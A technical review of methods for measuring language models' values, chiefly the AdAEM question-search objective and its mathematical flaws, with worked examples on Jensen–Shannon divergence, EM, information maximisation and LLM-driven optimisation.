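| Ethics | 0.85 (0.11 to 0.98) | 0.83 (0.44 to 0.96) | 0.64 (0.03 to 0.91) |
| Toxicity | 0.58 (−0.46 to 0.95) | 0.90 (0.63 to 0.98) | 0.44 (−0.26 to 0.83) |

The middle column mainly measures GETA's agreement with itself. The leaderboards are more independent, but they probably covered only some of the eight models, since those intervals are about as wide as one would expect from five. Converted to ordinary correlations, the static test's agreement with the leaderboards was −0.40 on bias, −0.48 on toxicity and 0.90 on ethics. GETA did much better on bias and toxicity but no better on ethics.

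For toxicity, the comparison depends heavily on the leaderboard. Static toxicity scores had a correlation of almost exactly −1 with scores on DecodingTrust, which adds instructions to its prompts to play a character who ignores the rules. A model that follows instructions well may score badly on that benchmark and still behave well with ordinary users.

The team removed parts of GETA to see what each contributed. Averaged over all the checks, the ordinary adaptive test had a correlation of 0.52. Using GETA's estimators with the existing item pool raised this to 0.72, and adding the generator brought it to 0.75. The generator improved the correlation on bias from 0.64 to 0.83, but the existing pool did slightly better on ethics and toxicity. By a standard text-similarity measure, the generated items were about as close in meaning to the existing items as other items from the same datasets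 were. So most of the improvement came from the estimators, and avoiding leaks is a stronger reason to write new items than accuracy is.

Five human annotators compared the models in pairs. Their ratings correlated with GETA's scores at 0.83 for bias, 0.93 for everyday moral judgements and 0.95 for toxicity, and with the ordinary adaptive test's scores at 0.74, 0.92 and 0.96. For the static test on moral judgements, the paper reports a correlation of −0.89. If the annotators rated all eight models, this figure must be wrong, perhaps because its sign was reversed. The static and GETA scores on moral judgements correlate at about 0.84, so no set of ratings could correlate at 0.93 with GETA's scores and −0.89 with the static test's.

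### What a single scale leaves out

GETA estimates how closely each model meets a standard that the designers set in advance. It keeps separate scales for bias, ethics and toxicity, but within each scale it does not distinguish between two models at the same level.

Suppose model A passes 90% of items about loyalty and 10% of items about fairness, and model B does the reverse. If the test has equal numbers of both, each model passes half, and the formula gives them the same level and the same chance of passing any given item. The items that separate the two models would tend to get low discrimination estimates, because passing a loyalty item, for example, is weak evidence of a model's overall level. GETA sets its generator to produce items with high discrimination, so it would steer away from the questions that best show which values each model prioritizes. A search for such questions needs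 an objective that rewards divergence between models.

### Other ways to pick informative questions

Fisher information suits a single number. Expected information gain is more general: it measures how much a question should reduce uncertainty about any unknown Z, such as a person's political opinions. With H for entropy and h for the answers so far,

EIG(x) = H(Z | h) − E_Y [ H(Z | h, x, Y) ]

where the average runs over the possible answers Y to question x. In the game of 20 Questions with eight equally likely objects, a yes/no question that splits them four and four gains 1 bit, while one that singles out a single object gains about 0.54. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the special case in which Z is the model that wrote an answer and Y is the answer's value label.

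*Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) used this measure to train Llama-2-Chat 7B. The model wrote several questions for each turn of the game, and the researchers trained it to prefer those with the highest gain. On one test set, it found the object in its first game 68.9% of the time, up from 56.7%, and its successful games took an average of 5.2 questions, down from 7.1.

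The gain is hard to compute for a person's opinions because, unlike the eight objects, they have no list of possible values. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, avoid needing a list by training a language model on many respondents' past answers, so that it can predict how a new respondent will answer questions that haven't been asked yet. To rate a question, the program simulates possible answers and measures how much each would narrow those predictions. Wang and colleagues report better results than their baselines on 20 Questions, opinion polling and student assessment. They did not test the method on the values of language models. Opinion polling is a similar task, but a pollster can learn from thousands of earlier respondents, and there are far fewer distinct models.

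*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory to 18 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It jointly estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty and discrimination. The data combine right/wrong marks with scores from a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The items cover coding, mathematics, specialist knowledge and everyday requests, but not values.

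In the three domains with answer keys, the tenth of items with the highest Fisher information gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. Choosing items only by how closely their difficulty matched the models' abilities was less reliable. The smaller set reduces testing only in later use, because Li and colleagues needed every model's answers to every item to identify the informative items.

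On everyday requests, which had no answer key, the ranking depended on the judge. Rankings from two different reward models correlated at only 0.25. Contested questions about values have no agreed answers either, so the results of a test built on them are likely to depend just as much on the judge.

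## A 2025 objective that rewards questions on which models differ

AdAEM compares models with one another, rather than with an answer key as GETA does, and searches for questions that make their value profiles differ. Duan and colleagues state this aim as a formula, derive a working version from it, and then alter that version so that a program can use sampled answers. The equations here come from the May 2025 preprint. The starting formula makes sense in outline, but both later steps contain mathematical errors, and the error in the second is more serious.

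### The formula

For K models, the best question x* is

x* = argmax_x { JSD(P_1, …, P_K) + (β/K) Σ_i JS(Q, P_i) }

P_i is the value profile of model i on question x, and Q is the profile of the values that the question's wording expresses. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the K profiles, which have weights α_i and mixture M. JS is the same measure for two equally weighted distributions.

The preprint calls the JSD among the models "informativeness" and the average divergence between the models and the question "disentanglement". β is the weight on disentanglement, and Duan and colleagues used β = 1 to build their benchmark.

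Comparing whole profiles picks up differences that comparing only each model's most frequent label would miss. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025), which tests the stability of models' answers to value questions, gives the example of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6). Both distributions have the same most likely answer, but the JSD between them is about 0.09 bits.

For two distributions, the measure never exceeds log 2, or 1 bit. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) applies the measure to a model's choice of the next token and cites this limit as a reason the measure is stable.

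### Values that come from the question

Some questions bring values into the answer through their wording. Duan and colleagues asked two models whether progressive teaching in primary schools might endanger time-tested practices that have kept education stable and a culture continuous. Any reply has to discuss tradition, even if only to say that it matters little here. AdAEM's classifier labels the reasons in an answer and ignores its stance, so it may well find tradition in the answers of both supporters and opponents of progressive teaching, in which case the label describes the question more than the model.

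The disentanglement term is meant to lower the score of such questions. Suppose the classifier finds tradition in the question and in 95% of the answers from each of two models. Q is then (1, 0) and both model profiles are (0.95, 0.05). The JS divergence between the question and each model is about 0.03 bits, so the question scores almost nothing for disentanglement.

Its informativeness score is also zero, because the two models have the same profile. The extra term is therefore not needed when every model echoes the question's vocabulary, but it would be useful when only some do, because this difference in style would raise the JSD among the models.

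The term does not reliably catch that case. Suppose model A's answers express tradition 90% of the time and model B's 10%, which gives an informativeness of 0.53 bits. If the question mentions tradition, A's profile is close to the question's and B's is far from it, and the average JS is about 0.41 bits. If the question does not mention tradition, B's profile is the closer one, and the average is the same. Both questions score 0.94 in total, although A may only have repeated the wording of the question that mentions tradition.

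As another side effect, the disentanglement term rewards any question that makes the models express a value the question doesn't mention, whether or not the models differ. For example, if a question does not mention tradition and both models bring it up in 95% of their answers, the average JS is about 0.86 bits. The question scores almost as much as one that splits the models 90 to 10, even though they agree completely.

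That may be partly desirable, since a question that elicits no values is useless. A few months earlier, *Value Compass Benchmarks* had proposed an objective that included this aim explicitly. It combined a divergence between models with a mutual-information term, which increases as the answers express more of the values on the list. The two terms can conflict, because if every answer expressed every value, the models' profiles would be identical and the divergence would be zero. The objective was meant to balance eliciting values with distinguishing models. AdAEM's formula strikes a similar balance, although the preprint presents its extra term only as protection against loaded questions.

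### The total-variation bound

To reach the working version, Duan and colleagues first write the JSD as a weighted sum of KL divergences from the mixture, which is simply its definition. They then replace each JS between question and model with the total variation:

x* = argmax_x Σ_i { α_i KL(P_i‖M) + (β/2) Σ_v | Q(v) − P_i(v) | }

A program can compute the absolute differences directly from the labels. The replacement would be safe if total variation were a lower bound on JS, because any question that scored well on the bound would then score at least as well on the original. The preprint's appendix claims exactly this:

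JS(Q, P_i) ≥ TV(Q, P_i)

The claim is false. For the distributions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the total variation is 0.2. The mixture is (0.5, 0.5), and the JS is about 0.029 bits, roughly a seventh of the total variation. In nats, the JS is an even smaller number, about 0.020. JS in bits is never larger than total variation, though the two can be equal, for example when the distributions are identical or have no outcome in common.

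A weaker lower bound does hold. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, puts the KL divergence in nats at no less than twice the squared total variation. The mixture of two equally weighted distributions lies halfway between them, so each is only half as far from the mixture as from the other. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both halves gives

JS(Q, P_i) ≥ ½ TV(Q, P_i)²  (in nats)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.0200 and the JS is 0.0201, so this bound can be very tight. It also holds after averaging over models, because the average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. A question with a high average total variation must therefore also have a reasonably high average JS, so the working version still favors questions on which models differ.

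Total variation and JS do not always rank questions in the same order. Suppose one question never expresses a value that a model expresses in 20% of its answers, while another expresses it with probability 0.35 and the model with probability 0.65. The total variation is 0.2 for the first question and 0.3 for the second, but the JS is 0.11 bits for the first and 0.07 bits for the second. For one model and one value, the rankings can differ only if the classifier gives a question an uncertain label rather than a plain yes or no.

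Replacing JS with total variation changes the balance between the two terms more than it changes the order. Total variation exceeds JS by the largest factor when the profiles are close, so the replacement inflates disentanglement most where the answers resemble the question. The main text also drops the division by K between the starting formula and the working version, which turns an average over models into a sum. The program refined its questions with four models, so this slip alone would quadruple the weight of disentanglement.

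The combined effect is easy to see with two models, one value and β = 1:

| Hypothetical question | Rates at which models A and B express tradition | Starting formula (bits) | Working version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions tradition, and both models echo it | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Splits the models, with or without mentioning tradition | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| Does not mention tradition, but both models bring it up | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.90 |

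The starting formula scores the question that splits the models slightly higher, while the working version gives the higher score to the question on which they agree. With a plain yes/no label on the question, total variation depends only on how often the models express the value on average, so spreading their rates apart does not increase the disentanglement score.

The table overstates the problem for a full profile of ten values, because two models can both differ from the question and still differ from each other. For example, one might stress achievement and the other benevolence. If the formula treats each combination of ten labels as a separate outcome, such a question gets the highest possible score on both terms. Restoring the division by K and choosing a smaller β would remove most of the remaining problem.

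### From values to whole answers

The informativeness term is harder to handle because no program can list every answer a model might write. Duan and colleagues treat the answer y as a hidden variable, much as DeNEVIL did with completions, so that the search can hold a batch of answers fixed while it looks for a better question. They replace the divergence between value profiles with one between joint distributions, which give the probability of each pair of value label v and answer y.

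The chain rule for KL divergence shows what this adds:

KL( p_i(v, y) ‖ p_M(v, y) ) = KL( P_i ‖ M ) + E_v [ KL( p_i(y | v) ‖ p_M(y | v) ) ]

Here p_i is the distribution for model i on the current question, p_M is the mixture over all models, and the average runs over the values that model i expresses. The search now tries to increase the joint divergence on the left-hand side, but it should increase the divergence in values, which is the first term on the right. The rest of the right-hand side measures how differently the models write when they express the same value. It is never negative, so the joint divergence is an upper bound on the divergence in values.

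A higher joint score does not guarantee a larger difference in values, because the score is only an upper bound on that difference. Suppose two models, A and B, express only the value of security but never write the same sentence. Each answer A can write is half as probable under the equal mixture as under A, because B never writes it. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2, so its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit, and the same holds for B's answers. The joint score is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for two models, even though their values do not differ.

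This example is close to the normal case, because answers of a few hundred words almost never match exactly, even when two models agree on every point. The generic and contested questions from the beginning have value divergences of 0.004 and 0.53 bits. If the two models have no possible answer in common, both questions get a joint score of 1 bit, with the wording term supplying 0.996 bits for the generic question and 0.47 bits for the contested one. A search that followed this score exactly would rank the two questions equally.

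There is a further difficulty when one classifier labels everyone's answers, as in the preprint's own definition of value strength. The probability of a label given an answer is then the same whichever model wrote the answer. It appears in both p_i(v, y) and p_M(v, y), and cancels in their ratio, which leaves

KL( p_i(v, y) ‖ p_M(v, y) ) = KL( p_i(y) ‖ p_M(y) )

The formula no longer contains the values. It now measures how easily someone who reads the full text could tell which model wrote it, and length, layout or a habitual opening phrase would be enough to identify the model.

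The preprint justifies the move to joint distributions in a footnote, on the grounds that when the joint divergence reaches its minimum, the models' value distributions must match the mixture too. This is correct, because identical joint distributions have identical value distributions. But AdAEM maximises the divergence, and at the maximum the joint distributions can be completely different while the value distributions are equal.

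The preprint reports using the IM algorithm, an established method that usually maximises a lower bound on the information one variable carries about another. Such a bound would suit this problem, because one could train a small program to guess the model from the value label alone and reward questions on which it guesses well. Good guesses would show that the labels differ between models, and the wording of the answers could contribute only by misleading the classifier that assigns the labels.

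The wording term can capture differences that ten broad value labels miss and a user might care about. For example, two answers labelled "security" may argue for different things, one for more police and the other for better insurance. The program that produced AdAEM's questions also avoids exact probabilities of whole answers. It scores value labels and text similarity separately, so two paraphrases count as nearly the same answer. The error therefore affects the questions less than it weakens the theoretical claim that the search maximises the stated objective. But because the program separately rewards differences in the text of models' opinions, some questions may rank highly for reasons that have little to do with values.

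### Differences and shared values

Even a perfect version of the formula would give a question no credit for informativeness if all models expressed the same values on it. Duan and colleagues accept this. They say that models may share some values, but that they aim to help users compare and choose between models, not to measure what the models share. They add that post-training has already aligned models with widely accepted values such as security, and that existing benchmarks measure these well enough.

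The practical argument for favoring questions on which models differ is persuasive. Questionnaires that match voters with political parties reasonably leave out statements that every party supports, because those statements don't help voters choose. A company choosing between two models that both condemn fraud learns more from a question about overwork or public protest, on which the models may differ.

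AdAEM reports a model's result as its rate of wins against other models, and *VALUEFLOW* (2026) gives some support for relative scores like this. It compared rating texts individually with ranking them against each other, using language models to judge how strongly each text expressed a value. The experiment sampled 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value and had several models rate them from −10 to 10. Different models sometimes gave the same text ratings on opposite sides of zero, and paraphrasing the prompt shifted the ratings. Ranking the texts reduced both problems and agreed better with human annotations. Because the experiment ranked texts rather than models, it supports scoring answers by comparison but doesn't show that the questions should be ones on which models disagree.

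The claim that existing benchmarks already cover shared values is harder to accept, because Duan and colleagues themselves criticise those benchmarks for saturated scores. If the scores exaggerate agreement, they are poor evidence of what the models share.

A profile built from disagreements also leaves out most of what a model values. Suppose models A and B both express universalism in 90% of their answers to each of nine questions. On a tenth question, A stays at 90% and B falls to 10%. Over all ten questions, their averages are 90% and 82%. A search for differences keeps only the tenth question, where the figures are 90% and 10%. Both pairs of figures are accurate, but a reader who took the second as a general description would badly misjudge model B.

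A value profile depends on the questions behind it, and AdAEM chooses its questions because a particular group of models disagreed on them. Adding a model to the group can change the questions, and therefore the profiles of models that have not changed. In the conference abstract, Duan and colleagues say that AdAEM can track how models' values develop over time. New questions and relative scores make this difficult, because if all models shifted together, their wins against one another would stay the same. Tracking values over time would require keeping a fixed set of questions and reporting the plain rates as well.

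Some of the disagreement may also be unstable. AdAEM's formula compares models on one exact wording of a question, so a gap it finds might disappear under a paraphrase. A difference between two models means little if slightly rewording the question changes each model's answers by as much. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses a close relative of the JSD to measure how much a model's answers differ from one another.

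Omitting shared values matters more for safety than for a customer comparing products. If every model in the group flattered its users or gave too little weight to animal welfare, a search for differences would be unlikely to keep the questions that showed it. Duan and colleagues say that measuring differences exposes weaknesses, which is true of weaknesses that only some models have. Finding a flaw shared by all the models requires an outside standard, such as the rules in DeNEVIL or the answer keys in GETA, though both have problems.

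## Alternating between answers and questions

AdAEM looks for questions that score well on its objective by alternating between two steps. The response step collects answers to a fixed question, and the refinement step then rewrites the question while keeping those answers fixed. The May 2025 preprint gives a scoring formula for each step, written as if the program could look up every probability. For black-box models, text-based scores have to replace the probabilities, but the formulas still show what the search is supposed to do.

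### The response step

A round begins with the question left over from the previous round. The program samples answers from each model i and has the classifier label them, which yields a set of values v_i that the model expresses. It then samples N answers that express those values and keeps the ones with the highest score. Duan and colleagues leave out the models' weights for simplicity and write the score as

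S(y) = Σ_i p_i(y | v_i) [ log p_i(v_i | y) + log p_i(y) − log p_M(v_i | y) − log p_M(y) ]

where p_i gives model i's probabilities on the current question and p_M gives those of the mixture of all the models. The terms in the brackets have these meanings:

- Value conformity, log p_i(v_i | y), is high when the answer clearly expresses the values.
- Semantic coherence, log p_i(y), is high when model i is likely to give this answer to this question.
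- Value difference, −log p_M(v_i | y), is high when the models as a group are unlikely to express these values.
- Semantic difference, −log p_M(y), is high when the group is unlikely to give this answer.

Value conformity matters because models often refuse to answer sensitive questions. A refusal may score well on semantic difference if it is typical of one model, but it expresses no values.

Semantic coherence and semantic difference together equal the logarithm of the ratio p_i(y) / p_M(y). This ratio has an upper limit because the mixture includes model i. With two equally weighted models, an answer that only one of them would give scores 1 bit, and with four models it scores 2 bits. The two value terms should work the same way, but they cancel when a single classifier labels every model's answers.

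### The refinement step

The program now holds the chosen answers fixed and looks for a new question x with a high score:

S(x) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij [ log p_i(y_ij | v_i, x) − log p_M(v_i | y_ij, x) − log p_M(y_ij | x) ]

Here y_ij is the j-th answer kept for model i. Its weight w_ij is p_i(y_ij | v_i) under the old question, so the weight is the same for every candidate question.

The first term, context coherence, is high when model i would still give its old answer to the new question. The second, value diversity, is high when the group would be unlikely to express the same values as model i, and the third, opinion diversity, is high when the group would be unlikely to give the same answer. The best question is therefore one where each model's answer is likely to come from that model but not from the others. DeNEVIL's refinement step also favoured prompts that made the stored completions likely,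 but it did not involve comparison with other models. AdAEM adds the disentanglement term to this score.

### One round with two models

Suppose models A and B answer the question "Should people be allowed to work long hours if they want to?" A expresses achievement in 90% of its answers and B in 85%. This example uses those overall rates instead of p(v | y) so that the value terms don't cancel. The overall rates are also closer to what the program compares. The example counts paraphrases as the same answer.

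In the response step, the program chooses between two answers from A that both express achievement. The first, that effort builds skill, appears in half of each model's answers. The second, that long hours are fair if people choose them, appears in 20% of A's answers and 4% of B's. For values, both answers score log₂(0.9/0.875), or about 0.04 bits. For wording, the first scores 0 and the second scores log₂(0.2/0.12), or 0.74 bits. After weighting by p_A(y | v), the total scores are 0.02 and 0.17, so the program keeps the second answer.

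In the refinement step, the program compares the current question with two rewrites. The table shows only A's part of the score, without the constant weight or the disentanglement term.

| Question | Rate of achievement (A, B) | Rate of the kept answer (A, B) | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people be allowed to work long hours if they want to? | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.20, 0.04 | 1.08 |
| Should people be allowed to work paid overtime? | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.34 |
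| Should people be allowed to work 70-hour weeks? | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.04 | 2.18 |

The overtime question makes the kept answer more likely from A, but B now gives it just as often. The question about 70-hour weeks wins because A still defends free choice while B mostly stops mentioning achievement. In the next round, an answer from A that expresses achievement will score log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits for values, up from 0.04.

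### A term missing from the refinement score

The formula for S(x) is derived from a joint divergence but omits one of its terms, log p_i(v_i | x), the log probability that model i expresses the values at all. The omission is harmless in the response step, where the question is fixed and the term is constant. But the term changes with the question, so the refinement step should have included it.

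Leaving it out amounts to adding the entropy of each model's own value labels to the score. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the separate profiles, so this addition cancels the subtracted term and leaves only the entropy of the mixture. Suppose A always expresses achievement on one question and B never does, while on another question each expresses it in half of its answers. The mixture is half and half for both questions, so both score 1 bit for values, although the models don't differ on the second.

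In the appendix, Duan and colleagues defend this feature. They split context coherence into two parts, one of which is log p_i(v_i | y, x) − log p_i(v_i | x), and describe that part as another form of disentanglement. It is high when the value comes from this particular answer and low when any answer to the question would express it. This guards against loaded questions. But a model may also express a value in nearly every answer because it gives that value a high priority, and the formula penalises that too.

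### How a language model rewrites the question

The program prompts a language model twice to get the new question. The first prompt contains the current question, the answers, their value labels and the score, and requests imaginative suggestions but not a finished rewrite. The second instructs the model to apply its suggestions. The result must still be a single yes-or-no question that asks the same thing, is no longer than the current version and adds no background information.

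These restrictions prevent the rewriter from raising the score with a long, slanted preamble. They also confine the search to questions close to the original. A change of topic, such as from overtime to renewable energy, has to come from another part of AdAEM, which proposes new questions and decides which topics to develop.

Rewriting continues as long as each round raises the program's text-based score by more than 0.5. This score isn't comparable with the bits in the table.

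### In what sense this is expectation-maximisation

For the comparison with expectation-maximisation (EM), Duan and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Radford Neal and Geoffrey Hinton. Neal and Hinton showed that both steps of EM raise the same function,

F(q, θ) = E_q [ log p(D, z | θ) ] + H(q)

where D is the observed data, z the missing information, θ the unknown quantities to estimate, and q a distribution that expresses one's current beliefs about z. For the researcher who lost the record of which model wrote each batch, D is the number of answers in each batch that express tradition, z is the lost record, and θ is the two models' rates. The E-step adjusts q with θ fixed, and the M-step adjusts θ with q fixed.

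F is never larger than log p(D | θ), and the two are equal when q gives the correct probabilities for z under the current θ. EM's guarantee follows in one line:

log p(D | θ_new) ≥ F(q, θ_new) ≥ F(q, θ_old) = log p(D | θ_old)

The middle step requires only that θ_new is better than θ_old on F, not that it is the best possible. Neal and Hinton used their view to justify such partial steps. This weaker requirement helps AdAEM, because a language model can be expected to find a better question only occasionally, and never the best one. If the rest of the chain held, an improvement would be enough.

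The rest of the chain doesn't hold for AdAEM. The first inequality requires the score to be a lower bound on the target, so that raising the score also raises the target. AdAEM's joint divergence is an upper bound on the divergence in values, so the divergence in values can stay the same or fall while the score rises. The final equality requires the E-step to make the score equal the target at the current question, which AdAEM's response step doesn't do.

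The two methods also treat the hidden variable differently. In EM, q is the researcher's belief, which she can change without touching the data. In AdAEM, the distribution of answers comes from the model under test. Selecting some of those answers does not change the distribution, but rewriting the question changes it immediately. EM also includes the entropy H(q), which stops q from settling on a single favourable possibility. AdAEM's selection of high-scoring answers has no such term.

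What AdAEM shares with EM is therefore the alternation: it holds one thing fixed while it improves the other.

### The information-maximisation algorithm

The preprint also reports using the information-maximisation (IM) algorithm of David Barber and Felix Agakov. It applies to any process that turns an input into an output, and tries to make the output reveal as much as possible about the input. As *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) sets it out, the algorithm relies on a lower bound on the mutual information between input X and output Y:

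I(X; Y) ≥ H(X) + E [ log q(x | y) ]

In this formula, q is a decoder, a program that guesses the input from the output. The bound is exact when the decoder gives the true probabilities. Otherwise it is too low by the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the decoder's, as *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) states explicitly.

For AdAEM's problem, X would be the model that wrote an answer and Y the answer's value label. The mutual information between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose model A expresses achievement 80% of the time and model B 20%. The best decoder assigns an 80% chance to A when the label shows achievement and an 80% chance to B when it does not. It is right 80% of the time and achieves a bound of 0.28 bits, which equals the divergence. An underconfident decoder that assigns 60% in both cases lowers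 the bound to 0.15 bits. A poor decoder can only underestimate how well the question separates the models, provided the average covers all the answers they might give.

The algorithm alternates between improving the decoder and improving the process that produces the output. *InfoGAN* (2016) used the same bound to train a generative network so that an auxiliary distribution could infer a hidden code from its output. The method can also work when part of the process is outside the researcher's control. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the input is a sequence of actions, the environment turns it into a new state, and the decoder infers the actions from that state. A black-box model could take the environment's place, and the question would be the part that the program can change.

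AdAEM's two scores compare each model's probabilities directly with the mixture's, without a decoder. The search therefore alternates as IM does, but lacks the lower bound that justifies the alternation. Adding a decoder seems feasible, since it would only have to guess which of four models gave an answer from ten yes/no labels. One answer per model would be too little data to train it, so it would probably have to learn from many questions at once.

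### Selection, single samples and proposals

Choosing answers for their high scores biases the estimated divergence upwards. If A expresses achievement in 80% of its answers and B in 20%, each of A's answers that expresses it scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, and each that doesn't scores log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32 bits. The true divergence is the average over all of A's answers, 0.28 bits, but keeping only the high-scoring answers would give an estimate of 0.68 bits.

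In practice, this bias may have been small, because Duan and colleagues set N = 1. With one answer per model, there is nothing to choose from, and the response step amounts to asking each model once for an answer with three reasons. But the score then depends on very little data. In the same example, achievement would appear in A's single answer and not in B's only 64% of the time.

Duan and colleagues defend using a single answer per question by arguing that a model gives similar answers each time. They sampled several answers from DeepSeek-V3 to each of 800 questions and had GPT-4o-mini label the values in them. They report an average similarity in meaning of 0.95 between answers, and a Jaccard similarity of 0.86 between value labels, which is the number of values found in both answers divided by the number found in either.

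The second figure still allows for a model's answers to the same question to differ often. A model would produce roughly that figure if it expressed each of its usual values, independently of the others, in about 92% of its answers. If it had six usual values, two of its answers to the same question would differ in at least one label about 60% of the time, and so would answers from two identical models. The check also used a large model, whereas three of the four models that AdAEM used for refinement had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and may have varied more.

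Unlike EM's M-step, a language model's rewrite can lower the score, so AdAEM's method is really hill climbing, a basic search method that tries a change, keeps it if the score rises, and repeats. In AdAEM, a language model proposes the changes. If the score has an upper limit and every accepted rewrite must gain more than 0.5, the loop has to stop eventually. With a score between 0 and 5, for example, it could accept at most nine rewrites. But it stops at the first proposal that gains too little, even though another small change in wording might have improved the question enough to continue.

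According to the preprint, the loop runs until convergence, and in the abstract of the conference version Duan and colleagues still claim that the process "theoretically maximizes an information-theoretic objective". The derivation supports only the weaker claim that the search should often find better questions, if the rewriter makes sensible suggestions and the score is accurate enough to identify them.

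As a safeguard, AdAEM rescores each finished question with nine models. A difference that arose by chance in the first four models' answers is less likely to appear again in new answers. The check is only partly independent, because the nine models include the original four.

### How good language models are at searching

The theory does not guarantee progress, so it matters how well language models can improve something by proposing changes and seeing how they score. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) tested this in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* with three recent Anthropic models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The models saw the earlier attempts and their scores, then proposed what to try next.

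One set of ten tasks used five standard mathematical functions, each in its usual form and in a disguised form with stretched, flipped and reordered inputs and rescaled outputs. Each search evaluated its function 120 times. Opus 5 came closer to the optimum on most of the tasks than a standard Bayesian optimiser, which fits a statistical model to the points it has tried and uses it to choose the next one.

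Part of that success came from memory, as Opus 5 recognised some of the functions from the values it received and recalled where their optima lay. Disguising the three functions with more inputs made its results clearly worse, while the Bayesian optimiser did about equally well with or without the disguise. Opus 5 also tended to do worse when it had to propose two or four points at a time.

The other tasks were to design molecules, written as text strings, that score well on 23 chemical criteria. Each search could evaluate only 210 molecules, whereas the original benchmark allowed 10,000. Opus 5 averaged 0.596, about the same as GenMol (0.590), a specialised model trained on a large collection of small molecules. ExLLM, which adds much more purpose-built machinery to a language model, did best with 0.738. On the tasks that Hu and colleagues show in detail, newer models beat older ones, and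 models did better in one continuous conversation than when they received the list of past results afresh each time.

Rewriting questions is closer to the molecule tasks than to the mathematical functions, because the material is text and a language model has already learned a good deal about which topics divide people. AdAEM's rewriter therefore plausibly suggests useful changes, and a 2026 model would presumably suggest better ones than the models available to Duan and colleagues. Given the advantage of a continuous conversation, letting the rewriter keep its record of earlier versions, including the ones that failed, may also be an easy improvement.

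The scoring is very different, however. Hu and colleagues chose molecules partly because the criteria are deterministic, so a molecule gets the same score every time and any improvement is real. AdAEM's score changes with the sampled answers and includes the classifier's mistakes. A stronger optimiser will be better at finding both questions on which the models' values differ and questions that merely confuse the classifier. Using a newer model to write the questions therefore makes it more important to repeat the measurements and check the labels.

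Knowledge of human controversies can also mislead the search. A rewriter may turn to abortion or immigration because people disagree about them, but companies may have trained all their models to give the same careful answer on those topics. A control experiment could measure how much the feedback helps by giving one rewriter the answers and scores and another only the question. Both would write the same number of versions, and the experiment would compare the best version from each on newly sampled answers.

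## Searching through an API, with text scores in place of probabilities

AdAEM's formulas compare the probabilities that several models assign to the same answers and values. Commercial APIs often return only an answer, so Duan and colleagues approximate the probabilities for black-box models with classifiers and measures of text similarity. They also add a procedure for choosing which topics to develop, because rewriting alone keeps a question close to the original.

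### What the formulas need

| Probability in the formulas | What it does in the search | What text alone offers |
|---|---|---|
| That a model gives a particular answer to a question | Keeps answers and questions matched | A measure of how well the texts fit together |
| That the group of models gives the same answer | Rewards answers that the other models would not give | A comparison with the answers that the others did give |
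| That an answer expresses a particular value | Rewards answers with clear values | A label from a separate classifier |
| That a model gives an answer, provided it expresses certain values | Selects and weights the answers | Sampling answers and keeping the suitable ones |

Researchers can estimate how often a model expresses a value by sampling answers and counting, but this is impractical for estimating the probability of a whole answer. If a model expresses achievement in 60% of its answers, a researcher will see that after a few dozen samples. But even if the model gave each token of a 200-token answer 90% probability, that exact answer would appear only about once in 1.4 billion samples.

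An API that reported the probability of each token it generated would help less than one might expect. In the refinement step, the program has to know how likely each of four models would be to write each of four old answers after a new question. That makes 16 probabilities for every candidate question, and an API that reports only on freshly generated text supplies none of them. Models that reason before they answer add another obstacle. The probability of an answer y to a question x is then a sum over every chain of reasoning r that could lead to it:

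p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(y | r, x)

The token probabilities in a single reply cover one chain of reasoning at most.

All four models that guide AdAEM's rewriting have public weights, so Duan and colleagues could have computed exact probabilities for them, but this would not have helped much with scoring wording. Suppose an answer from one model is less likely under each of the other three by just 0.1 bits per token. Over 200 tokens that adds up to 20 bits, which makes the answer about a million times less likely under them. The wording score compares a model with a mixture that includes it, so with four models it can't exceed 2 bits, and this answer would already reach that limit. Nearly every other answer would too, so the score would no longer separate good questions from bad ones. A looser measure of similarity is therefore useful even where the probabilities are available. It also takes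 much less compute than training an energy function for each black-box model, as DeNEVIL planned to do.

### Settings, refusals and repeat runs

A value profile depends on how the researcher samples the answers. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, a model that would otherwise express achievement in 60% of its answers may express it every time, or never, because it gives nearly the same answer each time. Where a provider fixes the temperature, part of the difference between two models' profiles may come from their settings.

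Refusals are a bigger problem for a search that rewards differences. Suppose three of four models cite security in their answers and the fourth declines to answer. With one answer each, the estimated rates of citing security are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.81 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a yes/no label. If the program left out the refusal, the divergence would be zero. A search that treats refusals as ordinary answers could raise its score by moving towards questions that one company has trained its model to decline. AdAEM's value-conformity term should penalize an answer that expresses no values, but whether the penalty outweighs the gain depends on how the program scales the two.

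Leaving out refusals can skew a model's profile. If a model refuses a third of the questions, its profile covers only the other two thirds, which are probably less sensitive. It seems best to report the refusal rate separately and to compare two models only on questions that both answered.

Providers also update and withdraw models. A laboratory that keeps a copy of Llama-3.1-8B can rerun that model's part of the search years later, but nobody can query a closed model after its provider withdraws it. Losing a model also affects the results for the others, because AdAEM scores each model relative to the group. If researchers save every raw answer with its date, model version and settings, others can at least relabel the old answers with a better classifier.

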